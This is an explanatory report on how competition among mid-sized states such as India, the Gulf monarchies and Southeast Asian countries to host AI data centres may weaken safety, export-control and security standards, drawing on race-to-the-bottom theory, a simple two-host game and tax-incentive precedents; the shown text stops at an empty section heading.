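# Competition among mid-sized states to host AI data centres, and its effect on safety, export-control and security standards

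## Who hosts AI data centres and who decides where they go

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings full of specialised computers that train and run AI systems. Most of the largest ones are in the United States. Many other governments want them too, including those of India, the Gulf monarchies and several Southeast Asian states. They offer tax holidays (periods in which qualifying income is exempt from tax), land, electricity, fast permits and sometimes public money, and the companies that build the sites can choose among these offers. A government that badly wants to win may be tempted to relax its rules for AI, and the dispute over this competition is about whether that happens.

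### What the building contains

The basic unit of an AI data centre is the rack, a cabinet of servers. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, describes a standard Nvidia rack. It is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 AI chips (processors built for AI work) and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Engineers pack the AI chips tightly so that they can exchange data quickly, but this produces more heat than fans alone can remove, so operators run liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and large chillers outside the building release that heat into the air.

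The industry states the size of a site in megawatts, partly because so much electricity is hard to find in one place. Another reason is that outsiders can rarely count the chips, but they can see the cooling equipment in satellite images and estimate the power from it. The usual measure is "IT power", the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to perhaps 1.2 or 1.4 times as much. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Amazon–Anthropic campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the biggest operating site in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

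The record size for an AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a 100-megawatt project that makes national headlines in a new host country is about a tenth the size of the leading site. Such a project is still expensive, as Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

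AI data centres do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by having chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the scale of training for a recent leading language model at 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) on hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. One answer takes roughly 100 trillion calculations, a trillionth of the training total, but ChatGPT alone had about a billion weekly users by June 2026.

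Sources disagree somewhat on whether training and inference can go in different places. In GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*, Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives the common view that training can happen almost anywhere with enough power, while inference has to be much closer to users because small delays matter. A calculation in Epoch AI's guide suggests that inference can be far from users too. A signal travels the 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model needs something like ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Driverless cars and AI-driven games are exceptions, and some countries require certain data to stay within their borders. But the calculation looks right for chatbots. If so, distance protects few hosts from competition for either training or inference.

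### Four parties, four ways to say no

A handful of companies build most AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These five are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres worldwide. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic work with companies like these to get computing capacity.

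All of the companies want more computing capacity soon. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Time to power, the wait from a project's approval or announcement until its first chips run, therefore weighs heavily in the choice of a country. Until a company has sunk money into a site, it can refuse and build somewhere else.

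The host state is the country where the data centre stands. It wants investment, jobs, tax revenue and some say over a technology that it expects to matter. It can withhold land, permits, a grid connection or favourable tax treatment, though governments differ in how much of this they control. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, points out that officials in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. An American project may have to deal with several utilities, regional grid operators, regulators, landowners and local governments.

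A data centre without chips earns nothing, so the country that controls the supply of AI chips, the supplier state, can veto a project abroad. The main supplier state is the United States, where the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip researcher Lennart Heim recalls that the United States extended its chip controls to more countries in 2023, notably the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

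The United States wants to keep advanced chips away from China, but it also wants other countries to build on American technology, in the hope that they will then find it hard to switch. A host that fails to get an American licence can turn to Chinese firms, and some hosts already work with them. GZERO Media reports that Range IDC, a Chinese company, has committed $5 billion to a data centre in Batam, Indonesia. But China has few chips to spare, so a host refused a licence has few lawful alternatives. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

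Lenders and investors also influence where data centres go. For years the largest companies could fund construction from their own earnings, but they increasingly borrow. Of five big American spenders, only Microsoft generated more cash than it spent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Lenders and investors want predictable revenue and a site that opens on time, and they can refuse to fund a location or charge so much that building there stops making sense. Insurers have similar influence. By one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting broke out between the United States and Iran, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. Money does not seem to be the tightest constraint on the industry as a whole, however. In an August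 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute.

Gulf governments offer capital as well as land and energy, so they can be both host and investor. A host with neither its own capital nor its own chips depends on three outside parties, any of which can stop the project.

### The bidders

The main contenders outside the established centres are India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore, with Brazil and Argentina as later entrants. Such countries are often called "middle powers", meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the United States nor China. The term is loose, and Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) applies it to countries under pressure to choose between American and Chinese technology, with examples ranging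 from India and Brazil to European states.

Even the shorter list includes India, the most populous country on earth, and Singapore, a city-state. Singapore is so short of land and power that some Malaysian data centres exist to serve customers there. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have energy and money to invest. All the bidders can supply sites, but they rely on foreign companies for the most advanced chips. Smaller states have started to bid on the same terms. Trinidad and Tobago, with 1.5 million people and large gas reserves, has signed agreements with American technology companies.

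### How much there is to compete for

The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined. The American share may be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release, puts it at 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, but the report also wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so this figure may be unreliable.

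An older count of large chip clusters by location gives similar results. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the clusters' combined performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats cluster data for China as a lower bound because they cover only systems that researchers could verify. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. For comparison, Stanford University's AI institute puts global capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (Stanford HAI, 2026).

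Spending has grown so fast that totals go stale within months. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion during the year, and companies and governments worldwide almost $1 trillion. By the end of October, Quiroz-Gutierrez could add up plans for as much as $828 billion from five American companies alone:

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
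|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | up to $88 billion |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the range at $720–740 billion without SpaceX, and those four companies spent 84 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier. These sums cover all capital spending, so some of the money goes to things other than AI. They still explain why countries bid for data centres, because one percent of $828 billion is more than $8 billion, a large investment for most of the countries on the list.

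### What a host gets, and what it does not control

Much of that money would not stay in the host country. Computing hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a site according to Epoch AI's figures, or about 80 percent according to Bank of America research used by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Companies buy this equipment from much the same suppliers wherever they build. The remaining fifth to a third pays for land, construction, electrical systems and cooling, and a host may have to import some of that too. Construction creates jobs, but they are temporary. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers in July 2025, while it was still being built.

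Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a broader case for hosting. A government with data centres on its soil can tax the operator, inspect the site, make cloud companies work with local partners and require some data to stay in the country. It can also run military and intelligence systems without relying on a foreign link that someone might cut in a crisis. They even compare hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, arguing that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of world compute could do real damage by credibly threatening to switch it off. This comparison is the most speculative part of their paper, which argues for more data centres in democracies. A host that carried out such a threat would also risk losing its next shipment of chips.

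They make a stronger case for a more modest claim, that a company with capital already sunk into a country is easier to regulate than one serving it from abroad. But governments gain this advantage only after construction starts, and they make their offers before then, when the company can still leave. The advantage also weakens over time, because operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. Each time, the company can put its newest equipment elsewhere, and the supplier state has another chance to refuse a licence.

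Hosting a data centre does not give a state control of the models that run there. A data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya remains largely a foreign operation, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge, and a model running there will fall behind without updates from its developer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems over the internet. A foreign company can therefore use chips in Malaysia without moving them out of the country.

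Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activity on a state's territory from activity by firms headquartered there. Of the 137 supply-chain elements they track, four are located in Vietnam, while Vietnamese firms account for one. Swiss firms account for nine, but only one is located in Switzerland. They write that neither connection is enough to establish government control.

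### The standards at issue

A safety standard is a rule on how developers and users test, report on and use AI systems. For example, Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to adopt a common duty to tell a regulator about serious incidents. A host state could write such a duty into law, but it could also drop it to please an investor.

Export-control standards cover who may receive AI chips or use them remotely, and how those rules are enforced. The United States writes the most important rules, such as the ban on passing advanced chips on to China without a licence, but it relies on customs officers in other countries to notice violations. Malaysia shows why this is difficult. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' trade records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while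 Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale diversion, the passing of controlled chips to a buyer or country without authorisation, but does not prove it.

Security standards protect chips, data and model weights against theft, intrusion and attack. The weights matter most to a developer, because whoever copies them has the model. One simple standard is a background check for everyone who enters the site. Epoch AI's guide explains that even this is demanding, because building a gigawatt-scale campus can involve thousands of people from many organisations.

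Good evidence that bidding for data centres weakens these standards would be a rule that a government loosened, delayed or left unenforced because it feared losing a project to a rival host. Generous tax terms alongside thin AI rules would not be enough, since a state may have had thin rules long before any company wanted to build there. Pressure from Washington can also change a government's rules, which makes the effect of competition harder to identify. The United States can demand tighter chip security in return for a licence, but it can also press for looser regulation. Chatham House notes that in February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, accused the European Union of regulatory overreach, and that the administration issued an order the same month condemning fines on American companies as "extortion".

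## When competition between governments lowers standards

Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about what happens when governments compete for people or companies that can leave. Some think the competition disciplines governments, much as it disciplines shops. Others think each government concedes a little more than its neighbour until all of them are worse off. Either can happen, depending on conditions that researchers can check, and AI data centres meet several of the conditions for the bad outcome.

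### The case for competition

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, asked how a government can learn which public services people want when anyone hoping to avoid the tax will understate their wishes. He argued that people reveal their wishes by moving. A family that cares about schools settles in a town that taxes more and spends the money on schools, while a keen golfer picks a town with a municipal course. If there are enough towns, the result comes close to what a market would produce.

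Tiebout's model rests on seven assumptions. People move freely, know what every community offers, have many communities to choose from and do not need local jobs, because he imagines them all living on dividends. Each community has an ideal size, set by some fixed resource such as the length of its beach, and tries to grow or shrink towards it. Finally, nothing one community does helps or harms another. Tiebout himself relaxed this last assumption, noting that a town suffers if the town next door enforces the law badly. Where such effects are large enough, he wrote, some joint authority may be needed, such as the state police or the FBI.

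The article is about residents choosing towns, but people have long used it in arguments about companies choosing countries. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax competition, calls it arguably the central intellectual foundation of the case for such competition. A 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which communities compete for mobile capital, fits data centres more closely. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, made the model central to his case against the race-to-the-bottom argument. Each community in the model sets a tax on capital and an environmental standard. More capital means higher wages, but attracting it means giving up tax revenue and clean air. Oates and Schwab showed that competition leads communities to choose the tax and the standard that are best for society. They lower the tax to the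 cost of the services that the capital uses, such as fire protection, and tighten the standard until a little more clean air is worth exactly the wages it would cost.

Revesz accepted that this result depends on the assumptions. A company with market power can extract a standard that is too lax, and a state with market power can impose one that is too strict. Large economies of scale can lead to either outcome. AI data centres look closer to these exceptions than to the model, because a host negotiates with one of a few very large companies over a single enormous project. But a host with spare electricity during a shortage also has some bargaining power.

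Revesz also doubted that central rules would fix a race to the bottom if one existed. He argued that governments barred from competing on environmental standards would compete on something else, such as other regulations or taxes. By the same logic, a cap on tax breaks could lead host states to offer cheap power or lighter AI rules instead.

### How a race starts

In a race to the bottom, governments lower a standard in turn to win investment, until all are worse off than if none had done so. Vogel and Kagan (2002) trace the idea to American company law in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a review of research on globalisation and regulation. A company can obtain its charter in any American state and then do business in all of them, so states relaxed their chartering rules to collect the fees. Delaware won with the rules that company managers liked best. In 1996, Swire described the environmental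 version, in which states set standards lower than they should to attract industry.

Chartering is an easy case because a company can change its legal home by filing papers, whereas moving a factory is harder. Debora Spar and David Yoffie, whose work Vogel and Kagan summarise, expect multinational companies to lower standards when their products or main inputs are much the same everywhere, when conditions differ a lot between countries, and when moving costs and the costs already sunk in a site are both small. These circumstances rarely occur together.

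Data centres fit the conditions under which competition lowers standards fairly well until construction starts. The racks are the same in every country, power prices and permit times vary widely, and many customers can use a site over the internet from anywhere. But a half-built campus is very hard to move. The pressure to lower standards should therefore be strongest while governments are bidding, and should return more weakly whenever operators replace their chips.

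### Two hosts and one project

A simple example shows when a host gains by lowering its standard. Two hosts, A and B, bid for one project, which is worth V to the winner. Lowering the standard causes the winner harm worth h, for example through accidents or lost public trust. The loser suffers no such harm, because it has no data centre for the weaker rule to cover. If both hosts lower their standards or neither does, each has a one-half chance of winning. If only one does, its chance rises by p and its rival's falls by p.

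Let V = 100, h = 20 and p = 0.5, so that the company always picks the laxer host. The table gives A's average result, then B's.

| | B keeps its standard | B lowers its standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its standard** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **A lowers its standard** | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

If B keeps its standard, A gets 80 by lowering its own and 50 by keeping it. If B lowers its standard, A gets 40 by lowering its own and nothing by keeping it. So A lowers its standard whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 40 each instead of 50, and the project still goes to one of them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

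Few companies care so much about a single rule, so p will usually be smaller than 0.5. Against a rival that holds firm, a host gets V/2 by holding firm too and (1/2 + p)(V − h) by lowering. Lowering pays if

p > h / (2(V − h)),

which is 20/160, or 0.125, with these numbers. Against a rival that has already lowered its standard, a host gets (1/2 − p)V by holding firm and (V − h)/2 by lowering, so lowering pays if

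p > h / (2V),

which is 20/200, or 0.10.

When p is below 0.10, both hosts keep their standards, and when it is above 0.125, both lower them. Between the two thresholds, either outcome is stable. At p = 0.11, for example, a host that lowers its standards alone gets 0.61 × 80 = 48.8, which is less than the 50 it would get by holding firm, so two hosts that trust each other to hold firm have no reason to change. But if the rival has already lowered its standards, a host gets 0.39 × 100 = 39 by holding firm and 40 by lowering its own. Each host therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, and a rumour that one is about to relax its rules could lead both to lower their standards.

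The example is crude. Real contests have more than two bidders and run over many years, and nobody knows p for AI rules. There is separate evidence on how far tax breaks and other incentives sway the choice of a site. For some rules, p may be negative. A developer that fears the theft of its model weights should prefer a host with strict security, and hosts would then compete by raising that standard. Companies are more likely to pay to avoid a vague reporting duty that slows a launch.

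### Harm that falls on other countries

So far the winner has borne the whole cost of the lowered standard. Now suppose that lowering it also costs other countries 90. Together with the host's own cost of 20, the total cost of a project built under the weaker rule is 110. That exceeds the 100 the host gains, so the world would be better off without the project. But neither host bears the 90, so the table and both thresholds stay the same.

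The problem gets worse when nearly all of the harm falls abroad. With h = 2, the thresholds drop to about 0.01, so even a very small advantage in the bidding makes a lower standard worthwhile. The hosts also have less reason to cooperate, because the value to each of them of a pact to keep standards up, h/2, falls from 10 in the original example to 1.

A host country whose customs officers ignore the re-export of chips to China loses little directly. The harm, as Washington sees it, falls on the United States, which wrote the export rule to keep those chips out of China. Model theft is similar, though less extreme. The developer loses its work, and the people a thief uses the model against may live anywhere, while the host mainly risks its reputation and, if Washington reacts, its future chip licences. A company that rents out computing capacity may not mind lax checks on its customers, even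 if it guards its own buildings carefully.

Spillovers of this kind can do damage even when governments aren't competing to lower standards. In *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities* (1996), Revesz described a state that keeps its own air clean by encouraging factories to build tall chimneys near the border, so that the smoke comes down in the next state. American states did something like this after the Clean Air Act of 1970, which limited pollution in the air near the ground. Revesz reports that the United States had only two chimneys taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. Similarly, a country that hosts data centres could have excellent data protection for its own citizens and still let export-controlled chips leak abroad.

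The remedy depends on who bears the harm. Two hosts in an ordinary race would both gain from agreeing to stop, but when the harm falls on other countries, the pressure has to come from outside. Beth Simmons's chapter in the volume edited by Vogel and Kagan describes how this worked with money laundering. Weak rules in small jurisdictions hurt the big financial centres, but the small jurisdictions did not want to tighten them and may have profited from the business. The financial centres therefore worked through international bodies to force them to. With chips, the United States is in a position comparable to that of the financial centres.

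### How a large market can pull standards up

Competition sometimes raises standards instead. David Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up* introduced the "California effect", in which exporters to a large, strict market adapt their products to its rules and then want the same rules at home. They want this because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and because strict rules at home hurt local rivals that have not adapted. Canada, for instance, progressively tightened its car emission rules in response to California and the United States.

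Vogel and Kagan conclude that the effect is most likely under four conditions:

- The rule concerns the product itself, not the way that a company makes it.
- The strict market is large compared with the exporting country's own.
- Meeting the rule costs little compared with the value of access to that market.
- The exporter's main foreign market is much stricter than its home market.

There is decent statistical support for the idea that trade can raise standards. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with stricter foreign emission standards raising those of developing countries that export cars and car parts. The same may hold for how factories treat workers. Greenhill and co-authors found that a country's labour rights depend on those of its trading partners, not on how much it trades overall.

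The condition about products is the difficult one for data centres. Fritz Scharpf, quoted by Vogel and Kagan, observed that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls. Consistent with this, the European Union often raised its product rules to the level of its greener members, but its rules on production tended to settle near what most members already did.

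A country with a large market can require AI models to pass certain tests before anyone sells them there, so rules on models could spread from strict countries to lax ones. There is little reason to expect market pressure to raise standards for site security, checks on cloud customers or chip tracking, unless buyers make inspections a condition of the contract. These standards govern how an AI service is produced, and a buyer in another country cannot tell from a chatbot's answers whether the data centre met them.

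### Tax, pollution and shipping

Corporate taxes give the clearest evidence that governments respond to each other. Vogel and Kagan cite a reassuring early result, Geoffrey Garrett's 1998 finding that effective corporate tax rates in rich countries had tended to rise as their economies opened up, without capital flight. A 2008 study by Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano was less reassuring. It covered 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 and found that each country's rate moved with the others' rates, but only among countries that let capital move freely. The removal of capital controls could account for almost all of the fall in rates. The average headline rate among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from about 32 percent in 2000 to about 24 percent in 2023. Governments have clearly been undercutting each other, but after four decades the average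 rate is still far from zero.

The evidence on pollution rules is different. If dirty industries moved to lax countries ("pollution havens"), air quality should worsen in poor countries as factories arrive and in rich ones as governments relax their rules to keep theirs. David Wheeler of the World Bank found that air quality had instead improved in cities in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States. Vogel and Kagan also report several studies in which environmental rules had little effect on where companies built. The usual explanation is that complying costs too little to justify a move, which corresponds to a small p in the example.

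That evidence is more than twenty years old, and some later studies found larger effects. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, also in 2008, followed 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Those whose pollution costs rose most also saw the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. Cleaner air does not rule out an effect from competition either, because, as Vogel and Kagan acknowledge, a government might have gone further if it had not worried about competitiveness. Gareth Porter suggested in 1999 that rapidly industrialising countries were "stuck at the bottom", with decent laws that they hesitated to enforce because they feared competition from one another. He offered no systematic evidence, but these are the kind of countries that now bid for data centres.

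Ship registries come closest to the Delaware case. A ship sails under the laws of the country where its owner registers it, and the owner can change registries without moving anything. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which own few ships, now register more than 40 percent of the world fleet by tonnage. Safety did not collapse altogether, largely because ships have to enter other countries' ports. Since 1982, European port authorities have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships. They detain dangerous ships and publish lists of the registries with the worst records, which then lose customers. A data centre stays in one country, so foreign inspectors don't get the same routine chance to inspect it.

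### American states and their data-centre tax breaks

The nearest precedent for competition between countries to host data centres is competition between American states. The states compete on taxes rather than safety rules, but for the same companies and the same kind of buildings. They typically exempt servers and other equipment from sales tax. Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, counts 36 states with tax incentives of some kind, while Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, puts the number with sales tax exemptions at around 38 to 40. The exemptions are worth a lot because operators replace their equipment often. Hong cites a Tax Foundation estimate that the operator of a $5 billion data centre could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment.

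States often did not know how much tax revenue they were giving up. Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that Ohio's exemption cost the state $1.6 billion, against a forecast of $136 million. In *Data center tax break created to boost economy, add jobs in Pa*, Huangpu and Caruso (2026) report official estimates that Pennsylvania will lose about $2 billion in revenue by mid-2031. The campaign group Good Jobs First, also cited by Hong, says that at least 14 states do not disclose their losses. Illinois went from six exempt projects in 2020 to 27 by 2024, and stopped publishing an annual figure during that period.

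These sums leave out what the data centres bring in. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster in the country, expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year. Opponents reply that the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes raise. The disagreement is partly about who pays. A county that collects property tax has good reason to welcome a project even if the state loses sales tax on it, which is the spillover problem on a small scale.

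In 2026 a good number of states turned round. McGeever (2026), in *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*, relays a count by the *Wall Street Journal* of more than ten that had paused or cancelled exemptions by September. The details vary a lot:

- Arizona froze its exemption for three years. Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, describes the freeze as part of the state budget, and MultiState, which tracks state legislation, adds that the governor had wanted to abolish the exemption entirely.
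- Illinois paused new tax breaks from 1 July, for two years.
- Ohio's governor, who had earlier vetoed a repeal, paused new approvals.
- Maine withdrew certain incentives from data centres that open on or after 1 August 2026, and Nebraska repealed a narrower exemption, according to Thomson Reuters' *States diverge on data center tax incentives*.
- Washington state ended part of its exemption, and its governor has proposed ending what remains for new data centres.

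Aton (2026), in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, reports that Virginia legislators agreed on a capped tax on the industry's electricity use but kept its existing tax exemption. The new tax could raise up to $600 million a year, according to Schiller (2026) in *Ohio has bipartisan models for changing course on data center tax breaks*. Schiller, who writes for a group that wants Ohio's exemption gone, adds that both chambers of Pennsylvania's legislature had voted for repeal by July, though separately, and that the governor of Texas also wants repeal. Even after a repeal in Ohio, companies with existing agreements could keep their exemption for buildings they have not yet started, because the repeal would cover only new agreements.

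Many states stopped at once because voters had noticed the cost to budgets and feared higher power bills, and officials had begun to doubt that the breaks did much. Schiller quotes Ohio's development director, Lydia Mihalik, as doubting that the exemption would be "as much of a deciding factor" in future. Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) also mentions signs that plenty of construction would go ahead without the breaks. If so, the states had been paying for breaks with a very small p. It is too early to know whether the states that withdrew will lose projects to those that did not.

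This reason to think a race can be reversed applies only partly to AI standards. A tax break eventually shows up in a state's budget, and the state's voters pay for it. If chips leaked abroad, voters in the host country would have no similar expense to complain about.

Analysts also disagree about whether these exemptions are concessions. Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a generally available exemption for business inputs makes the tax system more neutral. The standard reasoning among tax economists is that a sales tax should fall on the final buyer, because a company that also pays it on its machines passes the cost on, and the customer is taxed twice. On this view, a well-designed tax would never have collected most of the $1.6 billion in Ohio. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*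 makes a similar case and notes that most states exempt data-centre equipment.

The principle seems right, but most exemptions do not follow it. Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* observes that virtually all of them come with conditions. Virginia requires $150 million of new investment and 50 jobs paying at least one and a half times the local average wage, with lower thresholds in poor areas. Illinois requires $250 million and 20 jobs. A neutral tax would treat a small firm's server the same as a large firm's. Thresholds this large suggest that legislators wanted to attract particular investors, although some of the revenue they gave up may have come from a tax they should not have charged. For the same reason, a tax holiday in India or Malaysia should count as a concession only if it is more generous than the ordinary tax treatment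 of other industries there.

### How to recognise a real race

A government can loosen its AI rules for reasons unrelated to competition from rival hosts. It may have won an election on a promise to cut regulation, or it may think the old rules were bad. Research on taxes and trade suggests what to compare to tell whether competition caused the change.

| What to look at | A race between hosts | Unrelated deregulation |
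|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change follows a rival's offer or a company's threat to build elsewhere | The change follows an election, a court ruling or a general review |
| Scope | Mostly rules that cost data-centre investors money or time | Rules for many industries, including ones that cannot move |
| Which countries change | Those bidding for the same projects | Bidders and others alike |
| Records | Cabinet papers, bids or company letters name the rival | Officials cite growth, costs or principle |
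| Later behaviour | The rule tightens when rivals tighten or the host gains bargaining power | The rule stays as it is |

The comparison between countries is probably the strongest of these, because governments do not always record their motives and officials may mention a rival only to win an argument at home. If Malaysia relaxed a rule soon after Thailand did, while similar countries without data-centre bids kept theirs, competition would be a good explanation. Pressure from Washington should produce a different pattern, such as rules changing soon after a licence negotiation or a tariff threat in countries that had no close rival.

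The countries Porter studied kept their rules but did not enforce them, so inspections, staffing and prosecutions deserve as much attention as statutes. The effect of competition is hardest to detect when a rule is never adopted. For example, a ministry might draft a duty to report AI incidents, then drop it after a company hints that a neighbouring country has no such duty. A comparison of laws before and after would miss this because no existing standard has fallen. Consultation papers and withdrawn drafts are better sources, and it also helps to know whether the government wanted the stricter rule in the first place.

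## What India, the Gulf states and Southeast Asia offer

India relies mainly on tax breaks to attract AI data centres, while the Gulf monarchies rely mainly on energy and state capital. Most Southeast Asian governments offer the same kind of tax holidays that they give other favoured industries. Singapore has so little spare power that it makes companies compete for permission to build.

### India's exemption until 2047

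In the February 2026 budget, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Parliament enacted it in the Finance Act 2026, which the tax news site Regfollower dates to 30 March, and relaxed the conditions in August.

The exemption addresses a foreign cloud company's fear that if it runs a German customer's work on servers in Mumbai, India will tax part of the profit. A country normally taxes a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a taxable presence there, called a permanent establishment. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) describes how Indian authorities have treated machines alone as such a presence. In 2007 a Delhi tribunal held that Galileo, a travel-booking company, had one because of the computer terminals it supplied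 to Indian travel agents. A 2018 ruling took a similar view of MasterCard's processors, even though an Indian subsidiary owned them. *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* (2026), written by two lawyers for Bloomberg Government, argues that investors should value the tax certainty more than the exemption itself.

Four main conditions now apply:

- The foreign company may not own or operate any of the data centre's infrastructure or resources.
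- An Indian company must operate the data centre, as its owner or on a lease.
- The foreign company must make all sales to users in India through an Indian reseller.
- It must give the tax authorities whatever information the rules prescribe.

The exemption lasts for 21 tax years, from 2026–27 to 2046–47. Vasudevan and colleagues say this is about twice as long as usual. Indian cloud companies do not qualify.

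Lawyers and advisers disagree about what the reseller condition does. The Bloomberg Government article treats it as a way to keep income from Indian customers taxable. But Rao, in *Budget 2026 Explainer*, states that the foreign company owes no Indian tax on those sales either if it sells through a reseller. Vasudevan and colleagues also think the exemption can arguably cover what the reseller pays the foreign company. This second reading fits the official description better, because the exemption depends on using an Indian data centre and is not explicitly limited to foreign customers. If it is right, India taxes only the reseller's own profit, which may be small. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company such as a streaming service, which might store films in India but earn its money from subscriptions.

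Descriptions of the scheme from early 2026 are out of date. The March version required the central government to name each eligible foreign company and the electronics ministry to name each eligible data centre. An official note, the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), presented these steps as "regulatory oversight". The amending Act removed both requirements. It received presidential assent on 17 August and applies from 1 April, according to Rao's *India’s Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026*. The tax department explained the change by saying that the duty to file information is sufficient, according to TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*.

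Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reports that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had campaigned for this change to end case-by-case approvals. Nasscom also opposed using the scheme to impose conditions on investment, capacity or sourcing. The change removed a possible checkpoint, because the approvals would have given a ministry an obvious opportunity to ask who a site's customers were or how it protected its chips. The March conditions did not require the ministry to ask, and the government can still add conditions for data centres by rule. The stated reasons for the change were ease of doing business and legal certainty, with no mention of a rival host.

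Some tax risk remains. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor (2026) warn in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* that a foreign company with significant control over the servers could still have a permanent establishment, and could lose the exemption as well. A permanent establishment could also arise if a reseller habitually concludes contracts for the foreign company, or if the company lends staff to the reseller. A developer that wants its own engineers to guard its model weights inside an Indian site would have to consider this risk, because the tight control that helps security may complicate its tax position.

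The August exemptions also cover foreign diamond traders, suppliers of electronic components and certain investors in government bonds, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. Like data centres, most of these industries can move easily between countries, so the data-centre exemption looks like part of a wider policy of attracting such businesses.

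### The tax on 100 rupees of cost

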